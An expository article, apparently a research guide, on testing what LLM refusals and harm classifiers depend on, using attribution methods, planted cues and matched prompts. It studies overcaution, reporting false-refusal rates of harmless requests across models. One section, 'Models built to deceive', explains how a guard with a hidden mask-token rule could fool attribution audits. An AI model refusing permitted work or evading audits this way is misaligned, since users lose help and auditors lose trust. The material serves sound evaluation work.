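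Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious cues. So the maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject a defective model. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

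A refusal can also depend on something that, like the blur, has no particular location. A blunt tone is spread over the whole request, so even an accurate method might give every word a small score. And if a guard is oversensitive to a word that appears in none of the prompts under review, no attribution method will find that word. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the scores on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the output class it is supposed to favour. For a guard, that would mean computing attribution scores for the "unsafe" output on prompts that contain the suspected word.

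### Planted cues in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a similar test on text and got some much better results. They used movie reviews of two lengths and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. To each dataset they added extra examples, amounting to 20% of its original size, in which invented tokens determined the label. They planted three kinds of cue:

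- a single token that decides the label
- a token that decides the label only if a second special token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order decides the label.

For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so the model couldn't treat every special token as a signal.

They then checked that the models had learned the cues by testing them on new texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. Models trained with the cues were right more than 99% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones, and a faithful method should rank them at the top. The measure was precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for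 the others.

These are the results for BERT on the Wikipedia comments, the task closest to a harm flag:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 masked copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

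The simplest method did best by a wide margin. It scores each token by the overall size of the numbers in its gradient, ignoring their signs, and its precision was between 0.87 and 1.00 across all three datasets. Precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 when the same numbers were averaged with their signs, because positive and negative values can cancel. However, a score that ignores signs can't show whether a word pushed towards a flag or away from it.

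Increasing the number of points for Integrated Gradients from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but often missed one of the tokens in a two-token cue. A test with one planted keyword would therefore have overstated LIME's reliability for a guard that reacts to "strangle" only near "person".

The ranking of the methods reversed for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. On the same comments, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had a precision of 0.95 to 1.00, while the size of the gradient had a precision of only 0.37 to 0.56. Results on one network would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a method for the other. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, so some smaller differences may be noise, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be.

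According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), earlier methods that used attention weights to trace a large language model's output back to its context were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

Invented tokens are also easy for attribution methods to find, because they have no meaning of their own and predict the label perfectly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) made the test more realistic by planting actors' names in movie reviews and studying how a large language model used them. Changing the model's internal activity showed that its early layers added information to its representation of the names. Attention heads draw information from other tokens, and certain heads in later layers then picked up the names and shifted the verdict. The paper's new attribution method scores tokens through those heads, and it separated planted names from other words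 better than the existing methods it was compared with.

One way to choose an attribution method for a guard is to fine-tune a copy of the guard with a planted cue, check which method finds the cue, and then use that method on the original. This takes a fair amount of work and requires access to the weights. The planted cue is also probably easier to find than a real proxy, so a method's failure to find it is more informative than a success.

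### Matching annotated trigger words

The evidence on refusals initially looks encouraging, since SHAP reached an accuracy of 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B in a comparison by Yuan and colleagues. This accuracy measures how well the words SHAP highlighted matched the labels in their benchmark, XSB, which marks the words in each prompt that may cause a refusal. Yuan and colleagues call these labelled words the ground truth and chose SHAP for their later experiments because of this result.

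But the labels depend only on the prompts, so they would be the same for any model. They record which words look likely to trigger a refusal, so comparing attribution scores with them measures plausibility. If Llama refused a request because of its "how to" phrasing, a method that correctly highlighted "how to" would score worse than one that highlighted "strangle". A method that highlighted words from a fixed list of alarming terms, without running the model, might do quite well on this test.

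Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of XSB's safe prompts, so in most of them the labelled word didn't cause a refusal. If the comparison used only the safe prompts that the model didn't comply with, it covered about 29 of the 340. Either way, 0.82 isn't the probability that a word highlighted by SHAP caused the refusal.

The same methods do far worse against other labels. Across all of Islam and Surdeanu's guards and test sets, the highlighted words' F1 score ranged from 7 to 46 for SHAP and from 6 to 33 for LIME. Their labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which had to explain both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only when GPT-4o-mini had rejected the false premise. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, and XSB's prompts probably make the task easier because many contain one conspicuous alarming word. The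 gap is still large, and neither test shows which result better reflects what the models relied on.

Researchers still commonly judge attribution scores by how well they match a reader's view of which words matter. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words that mattered most for a label, then scored SHAP, Integrated Gradients and their own method against those rankings. One of their tasks was detecting hateful posts. On that task, GPT-4.1's rankings agreed with people's at 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, not far below the 0.62 agreement between two annotators. That is good evidence that the rankings make sense to a reader, but they were produced without the classifiers under study, so they can't show which words those classifiers relied on.

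*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures plausibility by comparing the selected sentences with references, and separately removes those sentences, or keeps only them, to see how the model's output changes. XSB could support the second kind of test. For each false refusal, an analyst would replace the word that SHAP ranked highest and check whether the model now answers, then do the same with another content word from the request as a control.

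### When methods agree with each other

If SHAP and Integrated Gradients both rank "strangle" first, the second result can add very little support to the first. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, which studied features inside a language model instead of words. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. They then trained a small classifier to predict from these features whether a sentence from a movie review was positive, and scored the features with three attribution methods.

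To measure each feature's effect, researchers increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded how far this shifted the model's output toward "wonderful" or "awful". They did this for 116 features that were active often enough to study.

The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients each correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.16 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. The methods share much of their mathematics, so they can easily make the same mistakes.

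Some of the mismatch may also arise because the scores explain the small classifier while the measured effects come from GPT-2, and the two may use the same features differently. The study also used a sentiment task and GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. It is therefore better evidence that agreement can mislead than that SHAP is bad at explaining refusals.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the scores on sentences with known edits. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the scores for the edited sentence ranked the features whose activity had changed above other features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's output still shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so removing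 the word usually did have an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

If something similar holds for words, attribution will be poor at explaining refusals caused by missing context. A model might refuse a question about lock picking because the user didn't mention being locked out of their own house. Attribution can't highlight that reason because no word in the request expresses it. The analyst would have to think of the missing context, add it and see whether the model still refuses.

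A feature inside a model can also get a high attribution score without controlling the model's decision. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a language model with a planted trigger connected to French output. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French text, even though changing it didn't control whether the trigger worked. Similarly, a feature that helps write "I'm sorry" could score highly in a refusal without affecting the decision to refuse.

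### Models built to deceive

A developer can also produce misleading scores on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in a 2020 paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP both run the model on many altered copies of an input, and these copies usually look different from real data. The researchers built classifiers that decided by race or sex on real records but used a harmless feature on records that looked like altered copies. The explanations could then point to the harmless feature.

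The same scheme would work on a guard. For example, a guard could flag every prompt containing "strangle", returning an unsafe probability of 0.90 if the word is present and 0.05 if it isn't. Its developer could then add a hidden rule for prompts that contain a mask token. On those prompts, the guard ignores "strangle" and returns 0.90 if "tangled" is present and 0.05 if it isn't.

An auditor now runs leave-one-out on the request about the lights, using mask tokens. Masking "strangle" leaves the probability at 0.90, so that word gets a score of zero. Masking "tangled" lowers it to 0.05, so that word gets 0.85. Every other word gets zero. Exact Shapley values would be the same, because every version except the full prompt contains a mask token. The auditor would conclude that the flag depends only on "tangled". But if someone replaces "strangle" with "handle", the prompt contains no mask token,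 so the hidden rule doesn't apply and the probability drops to 0.05.

Gradient-based methods can be manipulated too. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon retrained image classifiers so that their attribution maps changed drastically but their accuracy barely changed. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues altered the image instead of the model. With changes too small to notice, they could produce nearly any map they wanted while keeping the model's output almost the same.

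Deliberate deception is a realistic concern mainly when a company stands to gain from passing an audit and the auditor can't inspect the system. The best defence is to test with natural prompts that the guard can't easily distinguish from real traffic. This also helps with guards that weren't designed to deceive, since they may still respond oddly to masked text.

### What a score entitles a checker to say

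Suppose "strangle" gets the highest score in the refused request about the lights. If the score came from replacing the word with "handle", the checker can report how much the refusal score fell in this request with this replacement. The checker measured that drop directly, so the claim doesn't depend on a theory of attribution. If the score came from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, the checker can say that the word is a good candidate for a direct test. Neither result shows that the model generally refuses harmless requests because they contain "strangle".

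A broader claim that attribution scores are faithful needs to state which input changes it covers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a set of changes and a tolerance for how far the scores may be from the measured effects. A checker could say, for example, that for swaps among ten ordinary verbs in 50 household requests, the scores predicted the change in the refusal score to within 0.5. Others can check this claim, and it doesn't imply that the scores would also be accurate for changes to the chat template.

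Low scores are easier to misread. A low leave-one-out score shows that changing the word alone makes little difference in this prompt, but the word may still matter in other prompts, as guard A shows. A low Shapley value is less informative, because a word can make refusal more likely in some combinations and less likely in others, and these effects can average out to zero. If every word scores low and the model still refuses consistently, the cause may be redundant cues or something other than a word, such as the tone or the template.

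When a score changes from one calculation to the next, the right response depends on what else changed. If only the random sample differed, taking more samples should resolve the difference. If the baseline or the replacement word differed, both scores may be correct because they measure different things, and the checker should report each with its comparison. If the method differed, there may not yet be a result to report. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, one method gave the word "eastwood" in a movie review the highest score of any word, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on the name would have learned more by replacing it and checking whether the output changed.

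A score can be wrong even if it is the same every time. With the guard that has the hidden rule, "tangled" would score 0.85 however often the auditor repeated the calculation.

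## Testing a suspected cue with matched prompts

Swapping one ordinary word for another can reveal a dependence that attribution scores miss, as the guard with the hidden rule shows. An analyst who suspects a cue can test it by writing prompts that differ in that cue and comparing how often the model refuses them.

One swap in a harmless request doesn't show whether the request's purpose also affects the model's output. To find out, the analyst varies the suspected proxy and the intended cue separately, which gives four versions of each request.

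| | Alarming verb | Ordinary verb |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose | How do I strangle a person? | How do I stop a person from breathing? |
| Harmless purpose | How do I strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights? | How do I sort out a tangled mess of Christmas lights? |

The analyst writes many such sets, with different verbs and topics, and computes the refusal rate in each of the four cells.

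### Reading the four refusal rates

Let $r_{11}$ be the refusal rate when the alarming word and the harmful purpose are both present, $r_{10}$ the rate with only the word, $r_{01}$ the rate with only the purpose, and $r_{00}$ the rate with neither. Then

$$\text{effect of the word} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{11}-r_{01}) + (r_{10}-r_{00})\right],$$

$$\text{effect of the purpose} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{11}-r_{10}) + (r_{01}-r_{00})\right],$$

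$$\text{interaction} = (r_{11}-r_{01}) - (r_{10}-r_{00}).$$

Statisticians call the two averages main effects. The interaction measures how much more the word matters in harmful requests than in harmless ones. The refusal rates (in percent) of four hypothetical models illustrate different kinds of reliance.

| The model refuses because of | Both | Purpose only | Word only | Neither | Word effect | Purpose effect | Interaction |
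|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose | 95 | 95 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| The word | 95 | 3 | 95 | 3 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 95 | 95 | 95 | 3 | 46 | 46 | −92 |
| Only the combination | 95 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 46 | 46 | 92 |

The last two models behave like guards A and B. Their main effects tie, just as the guards' Shapley values did, but their interactions differ. In practice it's clearer to report the word's effect in each row of the design. Its effect on harmless requests, $r_{10}-r_{00}$, measures the false refusals it causes, and its effect on harmful requests, $r_{11}-r_{01}$, measures how much an attacker gains by leaving it out.

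The cell with neither cue is also needed as a baseline. If a model refuses 20% of harmless requests with the alarming verb and 20% without it, the verb isn't causing those refusals, and the analyst should look for something else the prompts share.

The test needs a model that refuses some of the prompts and answers others. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) asked six chat systems for messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone's movements, and changed only the description of the victim, from a stranger to an intimate partner. Four of the systems refused under 1% of requests in the main experiment, so their refusal rates could barely differ between the two descriptions.

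Whether there appears to be an interaction can also depend on whether refusal is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose an alarming word raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95% in harmful requests and from 3% to 13% in harmless ones. The increases of 15 and 10 percentage points suggest an interaction, but the odds of refusal rise nearly fivefold in both cases, which suggests there is none. Using logistic regression, which works in odds, Lyu and colleagues found that signs of the victim's resistance had a smaller effect on ChatGPT 5.2's refusals when the victim was a partner (p = 0.017). They found no such interaction for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model answered only 54 of 1,600 requests, which left little data for detecting one.

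### XSTest and its missing cells

The best-known set of contrasting prompts is *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as "killing time". Others name a video game, a historical event, a fictional character or a harmless target. The researchers varied the vocabulary and grammar within each type so that the 25 prompts wouldn't be near-copies of one another.

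They then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing the target of "kill" from a Python process to a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that score well on the safe ones by answering everything. In 2023, a version of Mistral 7B without a safety prompt refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with most of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt refused all the unsafe questions, but also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%.

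Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, with two labels for each reply. The two labels matched on 93.8% to 98.4% of replies, depending on the model, and the researchers settled the rest by discussion.

XSTest fills only two of the four cells, because its safe and unsafe prompts all contain alarming words or sensitive topics. A refusal to explain how to kill a Python process shows that the model failed to respond to the harmless purpose. To show that "kill" caused the refusal, the analyst also needs the model's response to a question about how to *stop* a Python process. Röttger and colleagues conclude that oversensitivity to particular words is the likely cause. This is reasonable given how many different prompts failed, but their design doesn't test it directly. XSB, a larger set from Yuan and colleagues with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, has the same gap. Many of its unsafe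 prompts are safe prompts with whatever made them safe removed or changed.

A much larger test set can have even fewer cells. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, trained small classifiers to imitate the refusals of 25 models and used Integrated Gradients to find the tokens that seemed to trigger them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new prompts around those tokens. The resulting benchmark has 450,000 prompts, all meant to be harmless, so a model that never refused anything, even dangerous requests, would get a perfect score. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse justified refusals.

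Current models now refuse too few of XSTest's safe prompts for us to work out what the refusals have in common. In Jordan's tests in August 2026, six commercial models each refused one to seven of these prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests.

### Writing and checking the prompts

A set of four prompts can start with the harmless request that contains the suspected word and a second version that replaces that word with an ordinary one. Changing the target in both gives the two harmful versions. As with masking, it helps to try several replacements.

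Lyu and colleagues followed this advice in their 300 pairs, which differed only in the description of the victim. They used four descriptions of a partner, such as "my wife", and four of someone less close, such as "a stranger". ChatGPT 5.2 answered 4.4 times as many requests when the victim was a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10.8 times as many. However, all four partner descriptions begin with "my" and none of the others do, so the grouping doesn't control for possessive wording, although the researchers say it does. Adding "my dentist" or "my neighbour" to the second group would have shown whether "my" contributed.

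Strangeness is another likely confound, because an alarming word in a harmless request often makes the sentence odd, as with "strangling" Christmas lights. An analyst can control for this by replacing the alarming verb with an equally strange but peaceful one, as in "How do I serenade a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" If the model answers that and refuses the original, strangeness alone doesn't explain the refusal.

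At least two people who don't know the hypothesis should then read the prompts one at a time, in random order. For each prompt, they write down what the user wants, decide whether the policy allows it and rate how natural the prompt sounds. Seeing all four versions together would reveal the suspected cue and encourage them to give the answers the analyst expects. The analyst should also compare the average length of the prompts in each cell. If harmful requests average 12 words and harmless ones 20, length could explain part of the apparent effect of purpose. Both checks need to happen before anyone runs the model, so the results can't influence which prompts stay in.

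Automatic generation produces far more pairs but makes these checks harder. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used it to turn harmful political requests into pairs on the same topic, each with one request that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. The 1,539 test pairs came from prompts collected before the researchers began controlling length. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to refuse political manipulation refused 91.88% of the harmful requests and 32.94% of the harmless ones. The gap suggests that the model responds to a request's purpose. The political topic might cause the refusals of harmless requests, but testing that would require similar requests about other topics.

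### When the label may be wrong

People may disagree about whether the policy allows a request. XSTest labels questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, as safe. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of these questions in 2023. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might want a model to be this cautious about privacy. They also suggest that it may be worth refusing a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, since attackers often disguise harmful requests as fiction.

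*CourtGuard* (2026), which applies different written policies to existing test sets, predicts few disputes over XSTest's labels, mostly involving ambiguous wording or judges who overreact to keywords, for example where it's unclear whether information is public or private. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that even within politics, a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different limits. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on the policy.

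A few disputed labels can change the false refusal rate a lot. Suppose 150 prompts are labeled harmless but 20 of those labels are disputed, and the model refuses 18 of the disputed prompts and 6 of the other 130. The false refusal rate is 16% with the disputed prompts and under 5% without them, so it makes sense to report both.

These disputes matter less when measuring the effect of swapping a word. If a model refuses a question about a fictional "massacre" but answers the same question about a fictional "battle", the wording changed the decision, whether or not the policy allows such questions. People only need to agree that both versions should be treated the same way.

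### Counting the pairs that change

Suppose an analyst has 150 pairs of harmless requests, identical except that one version contains a suspected word. The model replies once to each version, with these results:

| | Refuses without the word | Answers without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with the word | 60 | 30 |
| Answers with the word | 10 | 50 |

Removing the word turns 30 refusals into answers and 10 answers into refusals, so the refusal rate falls from 60% to 47%.

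McNemar's test asks whether this imbalance could be chance. If the word made no difference, each pair that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so 40 changes would be like 40 coin tosses. With $b$ changes one way, $c$ the other way and a small correction for working with whole numbers, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10-1)^2}{40} \approx 9.0.$$

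An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.003). The 95% confidence interval for the net drop runs from about 5 to 21 points, so the word probably matters, but its effect could be small or large. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would raise the p-value to about 0.02, because it ignores how much the requests differ from one another.

The 10 changes in the opposite direction might be random, or the word might make a few of these requests clearer and easier to answer. Sending the unedited prompts a second time would show how often the model changes its decision without any edit.

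That rerun is essential if the analyst starts only with prompts the model has refused. Random variation can then only turn refusals into answers, so any edit will seem to help. Jordan sent each model's refused harmless prompts four more times without changing them. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts with enough clear verdicts got both refusals and other replies. Under a looser rule for handling disagreements between judges, the range was 21.8% to 34.5%. A fair comparison uses new replies to both the edited prompt and the original.

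Errors in labelling replies can also look like a change in the model. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge, rechecked 218,901 replies that an automated judge had labelled refusals and flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. For one small model that tended to write long, evasive replies, correcting the labels reduced the measured effect of safety training from 20.5 points to 1.9. The average over all 26 models fell much less, from 7.3 to 6.2.

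Mislabelling is especially harmful when it affects one version of a prompt more than the other, which could happen if the judge also reacts to alarming words. When Röttger and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, it refused to classify 11 of the most unsafe replies. Having people check some replies from every cell, without seeing the prompts, would help detect uneven mislabelling.

### How many prompts are enough

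The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how many pairs change at all. If a fraction $d$ of pairs change in either direction and the net change is $\delta$, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the effect with about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. For the example, $d$ is 0.27 and $\delta$ is 0.13, so about 115 pairs would do. Detecting a net change of 5 points would take about 835 pairs if 27% of them changed, but only about 310 if 10% did. Reducing random variation in the replies therefore saves a lot of prompts.

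Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many sets of prompts if the four cells are equally noisy and independent, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large for the same number of sets.

New prompts improve an estimate more than extra replies to the same prompts. In another experiment, Jordan measured how an earlier refused request affected Opus 5's answers to 60 later requests. Collecting ten replies per request instead of one reduced the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten replies per request, increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60 reduced the margin from 19.4 to 8.7 points. For the same reason, five rewordings of 30 requests provide less evidence than 150 separate requests.

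A null result also needs a confidence interval. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the result would benefit other people or the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would benefit others and 76.5% of those that would benefit the user, a difference of −1.7 points with a 95% interval from −10.7 to 6.8. The stated beneficiary therefore probably doesn't change this model's refusal rate by 15 points, but could change it by 5.

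A model that passes every test prompt may still wrongly refuse other harmless requests. If it wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent requests would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false refusals per million harmless requests. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives this upper limit approximately. The limit applies only to requests like the ones tested, and prompts that researchers wrote by hand are rarely a random sample of what users send.

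Small sets of harmful prompts have the same problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses 15 clearly harmful biology prompts, sent five times each, to check that models still refuse when they should. It sets the expected refusal rate for a well-aligned model at 95% or higher. But a model that refused all 15 could still fail to refuse up to about 18% of similar prompts, and repeating each prompt five times barely lowers that limit.

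### Finding and testing suspects automatically

Matched prompts can only test a cue that somebody has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both suggesting possible cues and measuring their effects. They tested the older classifiers BERT and RoBERTa on several tasks, including labelling online comments as toxic, which is similar to flagging harm. They didn't test refusals.

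For the toxicity task, the procedure was as follows.

1. GPT-4o read comments without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each one as a rule in code that returns true or false, for example if the comment contains "idiot" or "stupid". Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against its description. Removing faulty and duplicate rules reduced 1,695 candidates to 223.
2. The program tested each rule's correlation with the labels on 70% of a sample of 5,000 comments, then again on the other 30%. It also corrected for the number of rules tested, since testing 200 useless rules at the 5% level would produce about ten false discoveries. The ten best rules that passed both tests went forward.
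3. A screening test looked at comments that matched a rule but had the opposite label to the one it predicts. The rule passed if the classifier wrongly gave these comments the predicted label more often than it gave that label to comments without the pattern. All ten passed.
4. GPT-4o rewrote matching comments to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule itself checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked the label.
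5. For each original and its rewrite, the program compared the classifier's probabilities for the predicted label. It confirmed a rule if the average drop was at least 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

The screening test corresponds to the harmless row of the four-cell design, but it uses existing comments, which may differ in ways other than the suspected cue. Rewriting produces the matched pairs. A full run on a different task cost less than $10 in model fees.

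All ten rules passed the final test for both classifiers. The average drop for BERT ranged from 24 to 67 points. But when a comment matched several rules, GPT-4o removed all the patterns together, so the effect measured for one rule could include the effects of the others. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern and kept the rest. Nine rules passed. The tenth, about interjections, had a p-value of 0.068, which is weak evidence either way.

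The largest drop came from removing derogatory terms such as "idiot". UNMASK counts these as a spurious pattern, but an insult is often part of what makes a comment toxic. A rewrite without the insult can still be toxic but much milder than the original, so a good classifier should be less confident about it.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Many words, such as "excellent" and "terrible", correlated strongly with the label. The researchers had enough reviews containing the patterns to test five rules on one dataset and eight on another, and they confirmed none of them. The average changes were only 0.26 and 0.67 points.

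So the procedure doesn't confirm every strong correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But by that reasoning, the procedure should also have rejected insults in the toxicity task. Redundancy may be a better explanation, since a film review usually expresses its opinion several times. The control covers only one classifier, trained once on each dataset.

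A small sample probably explains another negative result. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the rule with the strongest correlation failed the test for both classifiers. Its average effect was 7.4 points, larger than those of some rules that passed for BERT, but the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava think the classifiers don't use the pattern, although they estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured.

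One reviewer checked 100 rewrites that the procedure had accepted, half from the toxicity task and half from the sentence task. The correct label still applied in 94, and the pattern was properly removed in 98. With a sample of this size, the true share of rewrites that keep their label could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. The reviewer didn't assess fluency, tone or severity. UNMASK also compares each average drop with zero instead of with the effect of an equally large but irrelevant edit, so rewriting itself could account for part of the drop.

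Rules written as code also need careful reading, because a rule's description may not match what its code tests. One rule for film reviews is supposed to find "favorite" in a negative context, but its code accepts any review that contains "favorite" and the letters "no", even inside a word like "know".

Even a correct rule can only express features that a program can compute from the text, such as whether a word appears, the prompt's length or the number of exclamation marks. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes patterns of meaning, topic and style. A rule can count the word "please", but it can't reliably recognise a blunt tone. To test whether bluntness causes refusals, someone has to write blunt and polite versions of the same requests, then ask readers whether the versions differ only in tone.

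## What refusals and harm flags have been found to depend on

Harm flags depended on surface cues well before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit found that a classifier trained to detect toxic Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". People often used "gay" as an insult, so the word was much more common in toxic comments than in comments overall, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by inserting the names of different groups into the same sentence templates, an early use of matched prompts.

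It is easy to judge whether a refusal or harm flag should depend on the mention of a group, because hardly any policy treats that mention as harmful, but it is harder to judge for words such as "kill", which are often part of what makes a request harmful.

### Alarming words

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, tested how seven chat models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, handled harmful-sounding words in harmless questions. They listed over a thousand such words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the questions by hand. On average, the models refused 31.6% of the 300 test questions. Mistral 7B refused the fewest (7.3%) and Llama 2 13B the most (57%). The paper also says that every model refused more than 60%, but in its own results GPT-4 never refused more than 25.3%, even when the researchers altered the questions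 to look suspicious.

One of those alterations nearly isolates the effect of the word. The researchers took ordinary factual questions that none of the models refused, and replaced one word in each with a variable named after a harmful-sounding word, such as "unethical". They defined the variable in the prompt, so the question's meaning stayed the same. Llama 2 7B then refused 100% of the questions, GPT-3.5 76% and GPT-4 10%. Something about the prompts' surface form must have caused these refusals, but it may have been the odd format, which looks like an attempt to sneak a request past a filter, rather than the word. Repeating the test with harmless variable names would show how much the word added.

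Shi and colleagues also estimated how much the alarming word mattered inside Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using the gradient with respect to the models' attention weights. The word mattered about as much in XSTest's safe questions as in its unsafe ones. They interpret this as a shortcut. This is weak evidence about refusals, because the models were labelling the questions as safe or unsafe rather than answering them. The measure is also unsigned, so it can't show which label the word made more likely.

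The developer's instructions affect how readily models refuse safe questions. When a system prompt emphasised safety, typical refusals became much more likely as replies to XSTest's safe questions. For Llama 2 7B, the perplexity of these refusals, which is lower for more probable text, fell from 83.0 to 21.9. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in actual replies. Qwen2.5-7B answered 65.6% of XSTest's safe questions without safety instructions and 45.7% with them. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled also fell, from 35.3% to 7.7%, so the instructions seem to have made the model more cautious in general.

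Related models seem to share trigger words. Pu and colleagues used small classifiers to imitate the refusals of 25 models and found that "sneak" and "ians", the ending of many group names such as "Brazilians", scored highly for both the Qwen and Gemma families. Words about theft and insults scored highly across several families, while the triggers for Llama models were more varied.

These scores describe the imitations, though, and the researchers trained them all on prompts from the same two datasets. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists of statements about minority groups, which may be why a word ending scored so highly. The researchers also divided each word's score by how common the word is in English, so a phrase such as "can you help me" would rank low even if it contributed to many refusals.

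The false refusal rates in the same study come from the real models, so they are more reliable. Gemma models had the highest rates and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models the lowest. Larger Llama models refused fewer harmless prompts than smaller ones, but in the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models refused more. The researchers also collected 30,000 prompts that at least five models had refused, so different models fail on some of the same prompts, but this doesn't show which words are responsible.

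### Teaching a model to refuse one word

A training experiment can give stronger evidence, because the researchers choose the word. *Refuse without Refusal* started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no chat training and fine-tuned it on general instructions plus 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five keywords. In the comparison model's training data, the replies to these requests explained why they were dangerous, without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". For each of five other models, the researchers added a stock refusal to the replies to requests containing one chosen keyword, about 51 replies per model.

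They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per keyword. The table shows the percentage that the models answered.

| Keyword in the question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals for this keyword | Stock refusals for another keyword (average of four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 70 | 83 |
| kill | 82 | 76 | 82.5 |
| money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| steal | 64 | 52 | 65.5 |
| shoot | 88 | 72 | 88.5 |

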